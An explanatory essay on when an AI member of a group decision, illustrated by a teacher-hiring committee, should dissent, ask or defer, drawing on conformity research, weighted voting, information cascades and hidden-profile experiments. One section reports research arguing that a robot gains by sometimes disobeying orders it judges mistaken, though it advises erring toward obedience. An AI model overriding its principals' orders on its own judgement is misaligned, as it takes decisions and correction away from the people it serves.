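# When an AI member of a deciding group should dissent, ask or defer

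## An AI as a member of a deciding group

An AI group member is an AI system that takes part in a group's discussion and makes its own assessment of what the group should choose. For example, it might rank job applicants alongside the people who interview them, explain its ranking, question the others and revise the ranking after hearing their answers. In some designs it also votes. Like human committee members, it can keep arguing when further argument no longer helps, or give in to avoid conflict. The people in the group can also make mistakes, by following the AI without checking its assessment or by ignoring it.

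Companies have been announcing AI board members for more than a decade, and some have exaggerated. Deep Knowledge, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, said in 2014 that an AI would join its board. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AI was actually an observer, because Hong Kong does not allow non-human entities on boards. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone further. In *First in the Region* (2025), it presented SKAI, a neural network that analyses regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008, as an independent director with voting rights. The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chaired the first meeting in which SKAI took part, according to his office's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

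Making an AI a member of a deciding group does not settle when it should tell the others that it disagrees, when it should ask them something first, and when it should defer.

### Adviser, facilitator, member

Most research on AI and decisions has studied AI as an adviser to one person rather than as a member of a group. A doctor or manager gives the system a case, reads its recommendation and decides. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the person keeps the final authority in this early work. The person's colleagues may never hear what the AI recommended.

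A facilitator works with the whole group but gives no view on which option is right. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process interventions, which cover keeping time, drawing out quiet members and helping the group put together what it has heard, from content interventions, which cover recommending an option or bringing in new information. The AI facilitator in the study had no facts about the options and was instructed to make sure that everyone spoke and to keep a tally of pros and cons. A system that starts arguing for an option has become a member of the group, even if its designers call it a facilitator.

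An AI that only facilitates can still influence the group's decision somewhat. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) warns that an AI's summaries in live sessions may become the official framing of what matters. A facilitator whose summary gives five points in favor of one candidate and two in favor of the other has steered the group, even if it recommends neither.

A member has a view and puts it to the group. *Group Conversational Agents* (Yeo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 53 studies, uses "peers" for agents that contribute as human participants do. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (Jannach, Delić and colleagues, 2025) counts devil's advocates among these peers, meaning agents assigned to argue against whatever the majority favours. Because a devil's advocate would object in any case, the fact that it objects is no evidence of which option is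 better. But when a member with its own assessment objects, the objection is evidence, and its strength depends on how good that member's assessments usually are.

People also disagree about whether an AI can be a member at all. In the study *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), people designed AI roles for their project teams. One participant argued that a team member, unlike a consultant, must answer for the team's decision, and that an AI cannot take responsibility for what it says.

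### How the committee proceeds

Free conversation is hard to study and hard for an AI member, which has to work out when to speak. Researchers have therefore borrowed the nominal group technique, a fixed procedure that Delbecq and Van de Ven designed for groups of people. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes its classic form, in which members write down ideas in silence, read them out one at a time without discussion, clarify them together, and then rank them on confidential sheets.

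Suppose a school has one teaching post and two finalists, A and B. The committee consists of Ruth and Omar, both senior teachers, and an AI that has read the candidates' files. The procedure below is adapted to a choice between fixed candidates. It keeps the timings that Zheng and colleagues used when two teachers and an AI ranked student essays as a committee.

1. Silent judgement. For 15 minutes each member studies the material alone and writes down a ranking with reasons.
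2. Sharing. In random order, each member has up to three minutes to present the ranking and the reasons.
3. Discussion. For 15 minutes the members question one another about their differences.
4. Vote. Each member submits a final ranking separately, and the majority decides.

*MycoKey Round Table Discussions of Future Directions in Research*, written by the organisers of a research meeting that used the technique, explains that participants must not talk at the start, so that their ideas are their own. The silence lets Ruth and Omar each write down a ranking before the AI's ranking can influence it. It also protects the AI's first ranking from their influence.

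Three votes on two candidates cannot end in a tie, so the AI's vote decides whenever Ruth and Omar split. If the AI has no vote, it can still do everything in the first three steps, but Ruth and Omar can deadlock.

### Dissenting, asking, deferring

In the sharing round Ruth and Omar both put B first. The AI has put A first.

Dissent means stating, with reasons, a judgement that differs from the one the group is moving towards. The AI dissents if it tells the others that it ranks A first because the exam results of A's classes rose two years running and B's file contains nothing comparable. Saying only "I prefer A" does not count, because it gives Ruth and Omar nothing to check.

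A question asks another member for a fact or a reason. "What happened in B's trial lesson?" commits the AI to neither candidate, and it can be worth asking even when all three agree. (People also phrase objections as questions. "Shouldn't exam results count for something?" is dissent with a question mark.)

Deference means accepting the group's choice for action, whether or not one's own judgement has changed. An AI's judgement here means the ranking its model gives on all the information it currently has, which need not involve feelings or convictions. Omar's account of the trial lesson may change that ranking so that B comes first. This corresponds to what psychologists call private acceptance, which OpenTextBC's *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* describes as a real change of opinion. Or the AI may still rank A first but accept B because two of the three members want it and the school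 needs a teacher by September.

An AI in the second position can say that it still ranks A first but accepts the majority's choice of B. It can even vote for A and lose. The nominal group technique allows this, since facilitators are supposed to tell participants that they need not agree with every idea on the list, as McMillan and colleagues point out. But if the AI accepts B for the sake of a decision and says it has been persuaded, Ruth and Omar will count a third judgement in B's favour that does not exist. They will also lose their only signal that somebody should look at those exam results again.

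### Evidence and pressure

The standard explanation of why a group member changes its judgment in response to others comes from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, which distinguishes two kinds of influence. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person provides "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform with another's positive expectations, meaning expectations that bring good feeling when one meets them and alienation when one does not. The two usually occur together. If Omar frowns and says that B gave the better lesson, his remark provides evidence about the lesson, while his frown puts pressure on the other members to agree.

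Deutsch and Gerard's experiment tried to separate them. Students judged which of three lines matched a given line, and on many trials three other participants had already all given the same wrong answer. In one version, the others sat in the room and were working for the experimenters. In another, the student sat behind a partition, saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel and replied by pressing a button. Both versions gave the student the same information, but the partition kept the student from seeing the others react. Some students also wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, much as the committee does in its silent step.

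If a trusted measuring instrument contradicts someone's impression of which line is longer, that person may well reconsider, but Deutsch and Gerard thought this influence could hardly be called normative. It is doubtful whether this carries over to an AI member that greets the committee, argues and votes, because people may feel awkward about overruling it. Normative influence on the AI can mean that its answer shifts with what the others evidently want while the evidence stays the same. This definition doesn't require anyone to assume that a model minds being disliked.

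Conformity is moving towards the majority's answer because it is the majority's. A majority can be good evidence, so conformity is not always a failing. Deutsch and Gerard observe that an answer shared by three uncertain judges may deserve more confidence than the answer of one uncertain judge. That holds if the three reached their answers separately. If Omar prefers B only because Ruth told him to before the meeting, their two preferences for B reflect only one judgement.

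### Stubbornness and compliance

An AI member is stubborn if it keeps a judgement that it should have changed because of what the others said. It is compliant if it gives up a judgement when the others have pressured it but given no good evidence.

After the committee's sharing round, the AI has already allowed for the fact that two experienced teachers prefer B, and it still ranks A first because of the exam results. In the discussion, Ruth says twice that she and Omar are agreed, that time is short and that a unanimous recommendation would look better. None of this bears on who would teach better, so the AI is right to keep A first. Switching to B would be compliance, even if B went on to do very well at the school.

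Suppose Omar phones A's previous school and reports that, in both years, A took over those classes from a colleague a few weeks before the exams. The AI's whole case for A rested on the results, so it is being stubborn if it repeats them and still ranks A first.

In both versions two people oppose the AI and it keeps its ranking, so an observer who recorded only the rankings could not tell the sound decision from the bad one. Counting reversals over many meetings does not help either, because an AI that reversed itself in nine meetings out of ten may have heard nine good corrections, and one that never did may have heard only appeals for unanimity. The count also misses smaller changes. If Omar's call had cast doubt on only one of the two years, the right response might have been to keep A first by a narrower margin and say so. Measuring stubbornness or compliance therefore requires knowing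 or controlling what the others told the AI.

The same applies to designing a revision rule, which states in advance when the AI changes its ranking after hearing the others. Zheng and colleagues gave their essay-ranking AI such a rule to keep it from being too "stubborn". A rule based only on the number of objectors would treat Ruth's appeal and Omar's telephone call alike.

### When the people get it wrong

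Ruth and Omar can make the corresponding mistakes about the AI. Automation deference is adopting an AI's judgement because an AI gave it, without checking it. Omar does this if he switches to A because the AI has read every page of the files. If he opens A's file, finds the exam results and switches because of them, the AI has persuaded him in the ordinary way. Whether the AI speaks or writes may also matter. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* warns that spoken interventions carry more authority, and that participants may defer to the AI's framing or hold back disagreement.

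Disregard, the opposite error, means setting aside the AI's judgement because it comes from an AI, without weighing the reasons. Ruth makes this error if she says the AI is only software and never looks at the results. The argument about responsibility can lead to the same error. An AI cannot answer for a decision, which is a serious reason to deny it a vote but not a reason to ignore a fact it points out in a candidate's file, because who points out a fact does not affect whether it is true.

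How often a committee agrees with its AI is weak evidence of whether it checks the AI's advice, because a committee that follows the AI every time may have checked every time. The AI's rate of agreement with the committee is weak evidence for the same reason.

### When nobody disagrees

So far the AI and the people have started from different rankings, but in some decisions they all start from the same wrong one. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) devised a task to produce this situation, which later researchers call a hidden profile. Members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

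One of their illustrations fits the hiring committee. There are seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally convincing. Every member knows all four facts for B, but they have only one of the facts for A in common. The other six are divided among them. Ruth might have two from a conversation with A's referee, Omar two from the trial lesson, and the AI two from an appendix that nobody else opened.

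| | Ruth | Omar | AI | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For A, known to everyone | a1 | a1 | a1 | a1 |
| For A, known to one member | a2, a3 | a4, a5 | a6, a7 | a2 to a7 |
| For B, known to everyone | b1 to b4 | b1 to b4 | b1 to b4 | b1 to b4 |
| Facts for A against facts for B | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 7 to 4 |

Each member reasons correctly from the information they have and ranks B first. As Stasser and Titus say in a footnote, "best" here means the option that most of the group's combined information supports, which need not be the correct choice.

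The experiment used groups of four students choosing among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Some groups received complete descriptions of the candidates. In the others, each student saw all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, although the group together had all the information. Comparing the two kinds of group shows how dividing the information among members affects the choice.

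Stasser and Titus also explain why discussion may not fix this problem. A fact enters the discussion only if someone recalls and mentions it, so facts that more members know are more likely to come up. If each member who knows a fact independently has a 0.3 probability of mentioning it, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, while a fact known to one comes up with probability 0.3. Members are also more likely to mention facts that favour the candidate they already prefer, and both tendencies help B.

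The sharing round also makes matters worse. Three members announce B, and each hears two others agree, but this agreement adds little evidence because all three judgements rest on the same four facts.

An AI member in this position has nothing to dissent from, since it also ranks B first. It can still mention a6 and a7, which favour A, the candidate it ranks second. Ruth and Omar would then each know five facts for A and four for B. The AI would still know only three for A and four for B until it asked one of them what else they knew about A.

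## What theory says a well-judging member should do

Ruth and Omar put B first, and the AI put A first. Before it argues for A, the AI has to work out how much their agreement should count against its own reading of the files. There is an exact mathematical answer in one simple case: there are two options, one really is better, every member wants to find it, and somebody knows how often each member is right.

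### Weighing the judgements

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best decision rule for people who share a goal but differ in how well they can tell which action serves it, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, reached the same rule separately. If both options are equally likely to be right before anyone speaks, and the members judge independently, the group should give each member the weight

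w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and choose the option with the greater total. Here p is the member's probability of being right and ln is the natural logarithm. A member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

The logarithm comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. An AI that is right 80% of the time picks A four times as often when A is better as when B is better (0.8 against 0.2), so its choice of A multiplies the odds on A by four. A person who is right 65% of the time and picks B multiplies the odds on B by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If the judgements are independent, these factors multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

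| Ruth and Omar, who both pick B | Weight for A (the AI) | Weight for B | Chance that A is better | What the AI should rank first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 65% of the time, independent | 1.39 | 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24 | 54% | A |
| Each right 70% of the time, independent | 1.39 | 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.69 | 42% | B |
| Each right 70% of the time, relying on the same fact | 1.39 | 0.85 | 63% | A |

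Two independent colleagues who favor B outweigh the AI if each is right more than two-thirds of the time. At exactly two-thirds, each colleague doubles the odds on B, and together they cancel the AI's factor of four against it.

If the AI's two colleagues are right 70% of the time, their preference for B is evidence for B, even if neither has given a reason. The AI is therefore not being compliant if it moves to B because of their record.

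Giving everybody an equal vote wastes some of this information. Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong member deciding alone. Weighted voting raises this to 92.7%, because the two strong members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

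If Ruth and Omar are each right 65% of the time, a majority of equal votes on the hiring committee is right 78.7% of the time, which is worse than the 80% it would get by always following the AI. The AI's weight of 1.39 exceeds their combined 1.24, so under the optimal rule the AI's vote always decides. If Ruth and Omar are each right 70% of the time, equal votes are right 82.6% of the time, and always following the AI would make the committee less accurate.

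A school could not act on that difference because it could not measure it. After 100 past decisions with known outcomes, an observed success rate of 67% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so a true rate of 65% or 70% would be consistent with it. A school that fills three posts a year would need over thirty years to collect 100 decisions, and it still wouldn't know how the rejected finalists would have done.

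In place of a track record, Shapley and Grofman suggest having experts rate one another's competence or looking at how often each member agrees with the majority. Agreement with the majority would be a bad basis for an AI member's weight, because the AI could raise its weight by conforming. *The robustness of the optimal weighted majority rule to probability distortion* (2009) finds that the weights stay the same when people distort probabilities in the way the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described, but this doesn't help a committee that has no probability estimates.

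A member's accuracy can also vary with the kind of case. An AI that is right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time when the files contain full exam data and 60% when they contain only references. It should use the figure for the kind of case it is judging. Omar, who watched the trial lesson, likewise deserves more weight on how B teaches than on how to read a table of results.

### When two people rely on one fact

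Suppose Ruth and Omar both prefer B because the same colleague told them that B's trial lesson went well. Their two preferences then count as only one, so the chance that A is better rises from 42% to 63%.

For such cases, Shapley and Grofman recommend sorting the voters into blocs. Choices may be correlated within a bloc but should be independent, or nearly so, between blocs. The group finds the best rule for each bloc, works out how often the bloc would be right under that rule, and weights it as it would a single voter with that accuracy. Two people who rely entirely on the same fact make a bloc no more accurate than either of them. If Omar had also read the references for himself, the pair would count for more than one judgement but less than two.

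Large groups can be reliable even with a fair amount of correlation between their members' votes. Under the classical result on majority voting, a large enough group of better-than-chance voters is almost certain to be right. Lundberg (2017) notes that this still holds if the average correlation between members falls to zero as the group grows. This gives no assurance to a committee of three, because the result only applies to large groups.

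Members' errors can also be negatively correlated. Shapley and Grofman construct a group of three in which one member is certain to be wrong on each occasion, but nobody knows which. If that group is unanimous, it must be wrong. The example is artificial, but it shows why always treating more agreement as more evidence requires an assumption about how the members' errors are related.

An AI member can make its colleagues' judgements dependent. *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) models people who each form a ranking and then see the AI's first choice. Each person copies that choice with a fixed probability or keeps their own, and then they vote. In one example, 50 people choose among three options, and they are on average at least 30 percentage points more likely to pick the right option than any other. The AI is right only 20% of the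 time. If nobody copies the AI, the paper's formula guarantees the group at least a 79% chance of a right decision. If each person copies it with a probability of 10%, the guaranteed minimum drops to 16%.

These are worst-case guarantees, so the real loss could be much smaller. The guarantee falls even if the AI is always right, which Karge and colleagues attribute to the pessimistic way the formula treats the AI. The small committee allows an exact calculation. If Ruth and Omar are each right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the committee, with equal votes, is right 82.6% of the time when nobody copies anyone. This drops to just under 81% if Ruth and Omar each copy the AI half the time, and to 80% if they always do, even though the AI is more accurate than either of them. If Ruth and Omar were each right 65% of the time, copying the AI would help slightly.

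### What a question is worth

At 70%, the AI should rank B first if its colleagues judged independently and A first if they relied on the same fact. It can ask them which they did.

Suppose the AI thought the two possibilities were equally likely before anyone spoke. For each situation, the table gives the probability that the AI picks A while Ruth and Omar both pick B.

| | If A is better | If B is better |
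|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar judged independently | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098 |
| Ruth and Omar relied on the same fact | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.240 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.140 |

The four situations were equally likely at the start, so the AI can compare these figures directly. They add up to 0.55. If the AI doesn't ask, its best choice is A, which is right with probability (0.072 + 0.240)/0.55, or 56.7%. If it asks, it can choose B when the others judged independently and A when they shared a fact, which raises the probability of being right to (0.098 + 0.240)/0.55, or 61.5%.

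Ruth and Omar's agreement has raised the probability that they shared a fact from 50% to 69% before the AI says anything, because people who rely on one fact always agree, while independent judges often don't.

Asking the question gains nearly five percentage points, which the committee has to weigh against the time it takes. If Ruth and Omar were right only 65% of the time, asking it would gain nothing. A would lead at 54% if they were independent and at 68% if they weren't, so neither answer would change the choice.

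This calculation assumes that Ruth and Omar know what swayed them and say so truthfully, but people often can't reconstruct that. On the other hand, it leaves out the chance that asking "What did each of you base that on?" might also turn up a fact the AI had never seen. In the hidden profile, all three members rank B first because of the same four facts, and the formula for independent judges would put B at 96%. That committee needs the question more than any other, even though nobody in it dissents.

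### When members keep averaging

Real discussions run for more than one round. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen modelled how opinions change when members repeatedly move towards one another while remaining partly attached to where they began:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

Here xᵢ(t) is a number representing member i's opinion after t rounds. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of i's attention that goes to j, and each member's weights add up to one. The openness λᵢ ranges from 0, for a member who never changes its opinion, to 1, for a member who has no attachment to its initial opinion.

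In this example, the number is a score for A out of 10. Ruth and Omar each start at 4 with an openness of 0.5, and the AI starts at 10. All three give equal weight to every member, including themselves.

| The AI's openness | Ruth and Omar end at | The AI ends at | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never moves) | 5.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 (fully open) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The fully open AI affects the others' scores at first. After one round, Ruth and Omar have moved up to 5 and the AI has come down to 6. But Ruth and Omar are still pulled towards their starting score of 4, and nothing pulls the AI back towards 10, so all three drift down to 4 over the following rounds. The committee ends up with the same score it would have reached without the AI, so whatever the AI knew about A has no effect on the result.

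If all three starting scores were equally good evidence, the sensible pooled score would be their average, 6. The committee's average ends at 6 when the AI is as open to changing its score as its colleagues are, but at 7 when the AI never moves. In the second case, Ruth and Omar have shifted by 1.5 points only because the AI persisted, and they would have shifted just as much if it had misread the file when it gave its 10.

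The model's main weakness as a guide to conduct is that it treats openness as a fixed trait, whereas a good member's openness depends on what the others have just said. Its final scores are also those reached once further averaging changes nothing, and a 15-minute discussion may end before then. It takes experiments to measure how far real people move towards an agent that persists.

### Giving the evidence before giving way

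An AI that has good reason to accept B may still hold evidence for A that others need. When such evidence disappears from view, sensible people choosing one after another can settle on the wrong option, even though together they hold enough evidence to pick the right one. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), as did Abhijit Banerjee in a separate paper the same year.

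Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, describe the simplest version of an information cascade. People choose between two options in turn. Each has one private clue, which points to the better option with probability p, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues. The first person follows her clue. If the second makes the same choice, his clue probably agreed with hers (with a contrary clue he would have been undecided and tossed a coin). Their two choices are then stronger evidence than the third person's own clue, so she copies them whichever option her clue points to. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from her choice and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after.

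If people could see one another's clues, a long enough line would become almost certain of the right answer. When they see only choices, the probability that the cascade is a correct one is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which for p = 0.7 is about 75%, however many people join the line.

Suppose the school's governors must approve the appointment. If the AI switches to B and reports only that preference, the governors see three preferences for B and never hear about the exam results. The AI can instead say that it now accepts B because two reliable colleagues prefer B, but that it had preferred A on the files alone because of two years of rising exam results. The committee still chooses B, but the governors can weigh the AI's evidence.

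One such remark may matter. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile because each rests on only slightly more evidence than a single person holds, so a small public disclosure can break it. They add that behaviour is much harder to change where the group punishes people who deviate. A committee that resents objections may therefore stick to B for reasons unrelated to the cascade.

Speaking order also matters. If the first person's clue is only slightly better than everyone else's, the second person copies the first person's choice even when his own clue disagrees, and so does everybody after him. With a first speaker at 71% and the rest at 70%, the group ends up right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if everyone is at 70%, so making one member slightly better informed makes the group worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high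 court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which limits the senior judges' influence. For the same reason, an AI with a slightly better record than its colleagues is a poor choice of first speaker, unless the others have already written down their own rankings and will read out what they wrote.

Cascades also depend on how precisely people report their views. A choice of A or B looks the same whether the member was nearly undecided or almost sure. When people can respond by degrees, small differences in their private evidence usually show and others can learn from them, so a member helps the group more by saying "I put A at 54%" than by saying "A".

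Overconfidence can also help. In the survey's example, the second person slightly overrates his own clue, so he follows it when he should be undecided, and later people learn what it was. The benefit comes entirely from revealing the clue. An AI that can talk can reveal its evidence while being honest about how strong it is, so the example is not a reason to build a mildly stubborn AI.

Asking questions can also help a group choose correctly. *Social Learning with Questions* (Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian, 2018) studies people who choose in turn, each of whom can ask the person immediately before them one yes-or-no question. It constructs a set of questions that makes later people's choices almost certain to be right as the number of people grows. Some people ask a question whose answer can't change their own choice, because the next person will need to know the answer. An AI member that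 has already decided to accept B may have the same reason to ask Omar about the trial lesson, if the governors will read the minutes.

The scheme works only if the line is very long, answers are truthful, asking has no downside and everyone knows the question plan. A hiring committee cannot count on any of these conditions. But its members can give reasons and return to a point they passed over, which the cascade model leaves out.

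### When everyone has the same facts

After enough questions, the three members may have the same facts and still disagree. Ruth thinks two good years of exam results are weak evidence about a teacher, and the AI thinks they are strong evidence. The group can't simply add the weights above now, because no member has separate evidence.

Philosophers discuss this as peer disagreement. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga counts someone as your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. On his equal-weight view, you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. David Christensen reaches a similar position in *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007). In his example, two friends with equally good records of splitting restaurant bills in their heads get different shares for the same bill,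 $43 and $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own figure.

Elga argues that if you and a friend disagree many times, and each time you favour your own conclusion as probably right, you will soon have grounds for thinking yourself the better judge, even though nobody has checked any of the answers.

Thomas Kelly objects, most fully in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), that the equal-weight view leaves out the evidence the two people were arguing about. Even if one of them has reasoned well from it and the other badly, the view requires both to move to the midpoint between their opinions. If both have misread the evidence in the same direction, that midpoint is badly supported too. Kelly thinks a reasonable conclusion depends on all the evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees.

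Defenders of equal weight can reply that people who have misread the evidence usually feel as sure as people who have read it correctly. This makes it hard to follow an instruction to hold firm when one has reasoned well, and an AI has the same difficulty if it checks its reasoning by the process that produced it. Kelly is right about what would justify the AI's conclusion, but the AI also needs an observable sign of whether it has reasoned well. For a disputed sum or a misread column, the committee can check the file. For Ruth's doubt about exam results, the AI can ask how often it and Ruth have each been right in similar past disagreements.

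That figure differs from a member's overall record. If an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time judge independently, they disagree in 38% of cases, and the AI is right in 63% of those. On these figures, the AI shouldn't count Ruth as a peer in Elga's sense, but it shouldn't dismiss her either. On questions about classroom behaviour, Ruth could easily be the one who is right more often when they disagree.

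Giving people's judgments equal weight also doesn't always mean averaging them. If two equally reliable people have separate evidence and each puts B at 70%, their combined evidence justifies about 84%. Averaging would give 70%, which may be right if they have read the same file in the same way. The AI therefore needs to know which case applies before it combines their percentages.

### More than two candidates

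Now add a third finalist, C. Shapley and Grofman point out that a group can break a longer list into a series of choices between two options, though the procedure it uses can affect how likely it is to choose correctly. With rankings, the series can also go round in a circle:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | C |
| Omar | B | C | A |
| AI | C | A | B |

Ruth and the AI prefer A to B, Ruth and Omar prefer B to C, and Omar and the AI prefer C to A. Every candidate loses to one of the others by two votes to one, although each member's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in the eighteenth century.

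Which teacher the committee hires then depends on the order of voting. If it first compares A with B and then puts the winner against C, it hires C. If it starts with B and C, it hires A, and if it starts with A and C, it hires B. An AI that both ranks the candidates and manages the agenda therefore has much control over the result.

Small revisions can be just as decisive. If the AI swaps its top two and ranks A, C, B, then A beats both of the others. If it swaps its bottom two and ranks C, B, A, then B beats both, so the AI has settled the appointment even though it still ranks C first. It should therefore revise each comparison separately, on evidence that bears on that comparison. Omar's news about A's exam classes affects how A compares with B and with C, but gives the AI no reason to change how it compares B with C.

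Condorcet's remedy for a cycle of three was to discard the majority with the weakest support. Here all three majorities are two to one, so the vote counts don't show which to discard. Under the log-odds weights, if the AI is right 80% of the time on every comparison and its colleagues 70%, the weakest majority is Ruth and Omar's preference for B over C. Discarding it leaves the AI's own ranking of C, A, B. That calculation treats each member's comparisons as independent, but they can't be, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has to rank A above C.

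Adding up scores avoids cycles because each candidate gets a single total. Karge and colleagues give an example in which three agents diagnose a patient, and a higher number means the agent finds the diagnosis less plausible. The first agent gives flu 0 and a cold 4, while the other two each give flu 3 and a cold 0. Flu totals 6 and the cold totals 4, so the cold wins. But if the first agent had used numbers twice as large for the same opinion, the cold would have totaled 8 and flu would have won. A committee that adds up scores therefore has to make sure its AI and its people mean the same thing by a 4. Karge and colleagues prove their guarantees only for first choices and leave full rankings to later work.

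### Deferring on what the school wants

So far everyone has wanted the same thing. Ruth might instead say that the school should hire the candidate who will look after struggling pupils, even if exam results suffer. The AI's 80% record at predicting exam results gives it no special authority on whether they matter most. Shapley and Grofman exclude cases in which people's preferences differ so much that they can't agree on the criteria. But they add that many apparent disagreements about ends turn out to be about an action's likely consequences. Ruth may, for example, believe that A neglects weaker pupils, which the AI can check.

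Even an AI that serves only people's aims may have reason to disobey some of their orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a person who gives orders to a robot that tries to achieve what she values. She knows what she values, but the robot has to infer it from her orders, and she sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra value the robot gains, on average, over one that always obeys.

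"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot that has a correct model of a person and acts on its best estimate of her values does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys her. Complete obedience is the best policy only if she never gives a mistaken order. Otherwise the robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run, the more mistakes she makes, the more it gains.

The proof depends on the robot having the right model of what she might care about. Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations. When the robot's model lacked some of the features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model contained extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the one that always obeyed. They advise that, for now, robots should "err on the side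 of obedience".

One safeguard is to have the robot obey the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them. For each order, it checks whether its model would have led it to obey if that order had been the person's first. If the model fails this check too often, it is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations where the model was missing features, this robot did better than one without the safeguard.

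An AI member can apply the same caution. Suppose the advertisement put exam results first and Ruth and Omar still prefer B. They may have forgotten their own criterion, and the AI should point out the mismatch. Or the school may urgently need someone to run the sixth form, a need nobody recorded in the files. If Ruth and Omar's choices keep looking like mistakes to the AI, it should doubt its own understanding of what the school needs and ask them about it.

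An AI member's situation differs from the robot's in two ways. Milli and colleagues assume one person with one fixed set of values, but Ruth and Omar may want different things, and an AI that inferred a compromise between them would be making a political choice on their behalf. The robot can object only by disobeying, while an AI member can say that B looks like the wrong choice if exam results come first, ask whether they still do, and accept Ruth and Omar's answer.

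## Experiments on dissent in all-human groups

The calculations above treat a member's disagreement as evidence about which option is better. Disagreement can also change what the other members tell one another, which may help the group even if the dissenter is wrong.

### When the dissenter is wrong

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose a long-haul pilot from four candidates. Across all the facts, candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet showed four good points and two bad ones for A, B and D, and three good and three bad for C, so most students preferred a candidate who was worse than C. Each student studied the sheet alone, wrote down a preference and handed everything back. The experimenters then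 used these preferences to form the groups. Every group knew that one candidate was clearly the best, and its decision had to be unanimous.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed and one preferred C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |

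A student who preferred C had no more information than the others, so she could not have proved on her own that C was best. Yet the groups with one such student chose C nearly two-thirds of the time, compared with the one-third expected if each candidate's chance had matched their share of the initial support.

Students who all favor wrong candidates can still lead one another to the right one, C, if they disagree. Most of the facts that only one student knew were bad points of A, B and D. When one student wants A and another wants B, each has a reason to bring up the bad points of the other's choice. Both candidates then look worse, and C starts to look better. When everyone wants A, nobody has much reason to mention any of these facts.

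Videotapes of the discussions support this explanation. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Even when nobody preferred C, groups that disagreed mentioned 58% of the facts about C, compared with 46% for groups that agreed. In one group, the members named their preferences, found that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts. More talk may not be enough, since Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite experiments in which groups discussed more without choosing better. The groups that disagreed were also less inclined to repeat facts that everyone already knew or that supported the speaker's preference.

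A dissenter who is wrong may also make it easier for others to speak up. In Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments of the 1950s, which Deutsch and Gerard built on, people went along with a wrong majority much less often once one other person broke with it, even if that person's answer was further off than the majority's. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, concludes in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power comes from being unanimous. If Omar has private doubts about B, the AI's objection may lead him to voice them, whether or not A is the better teacher.

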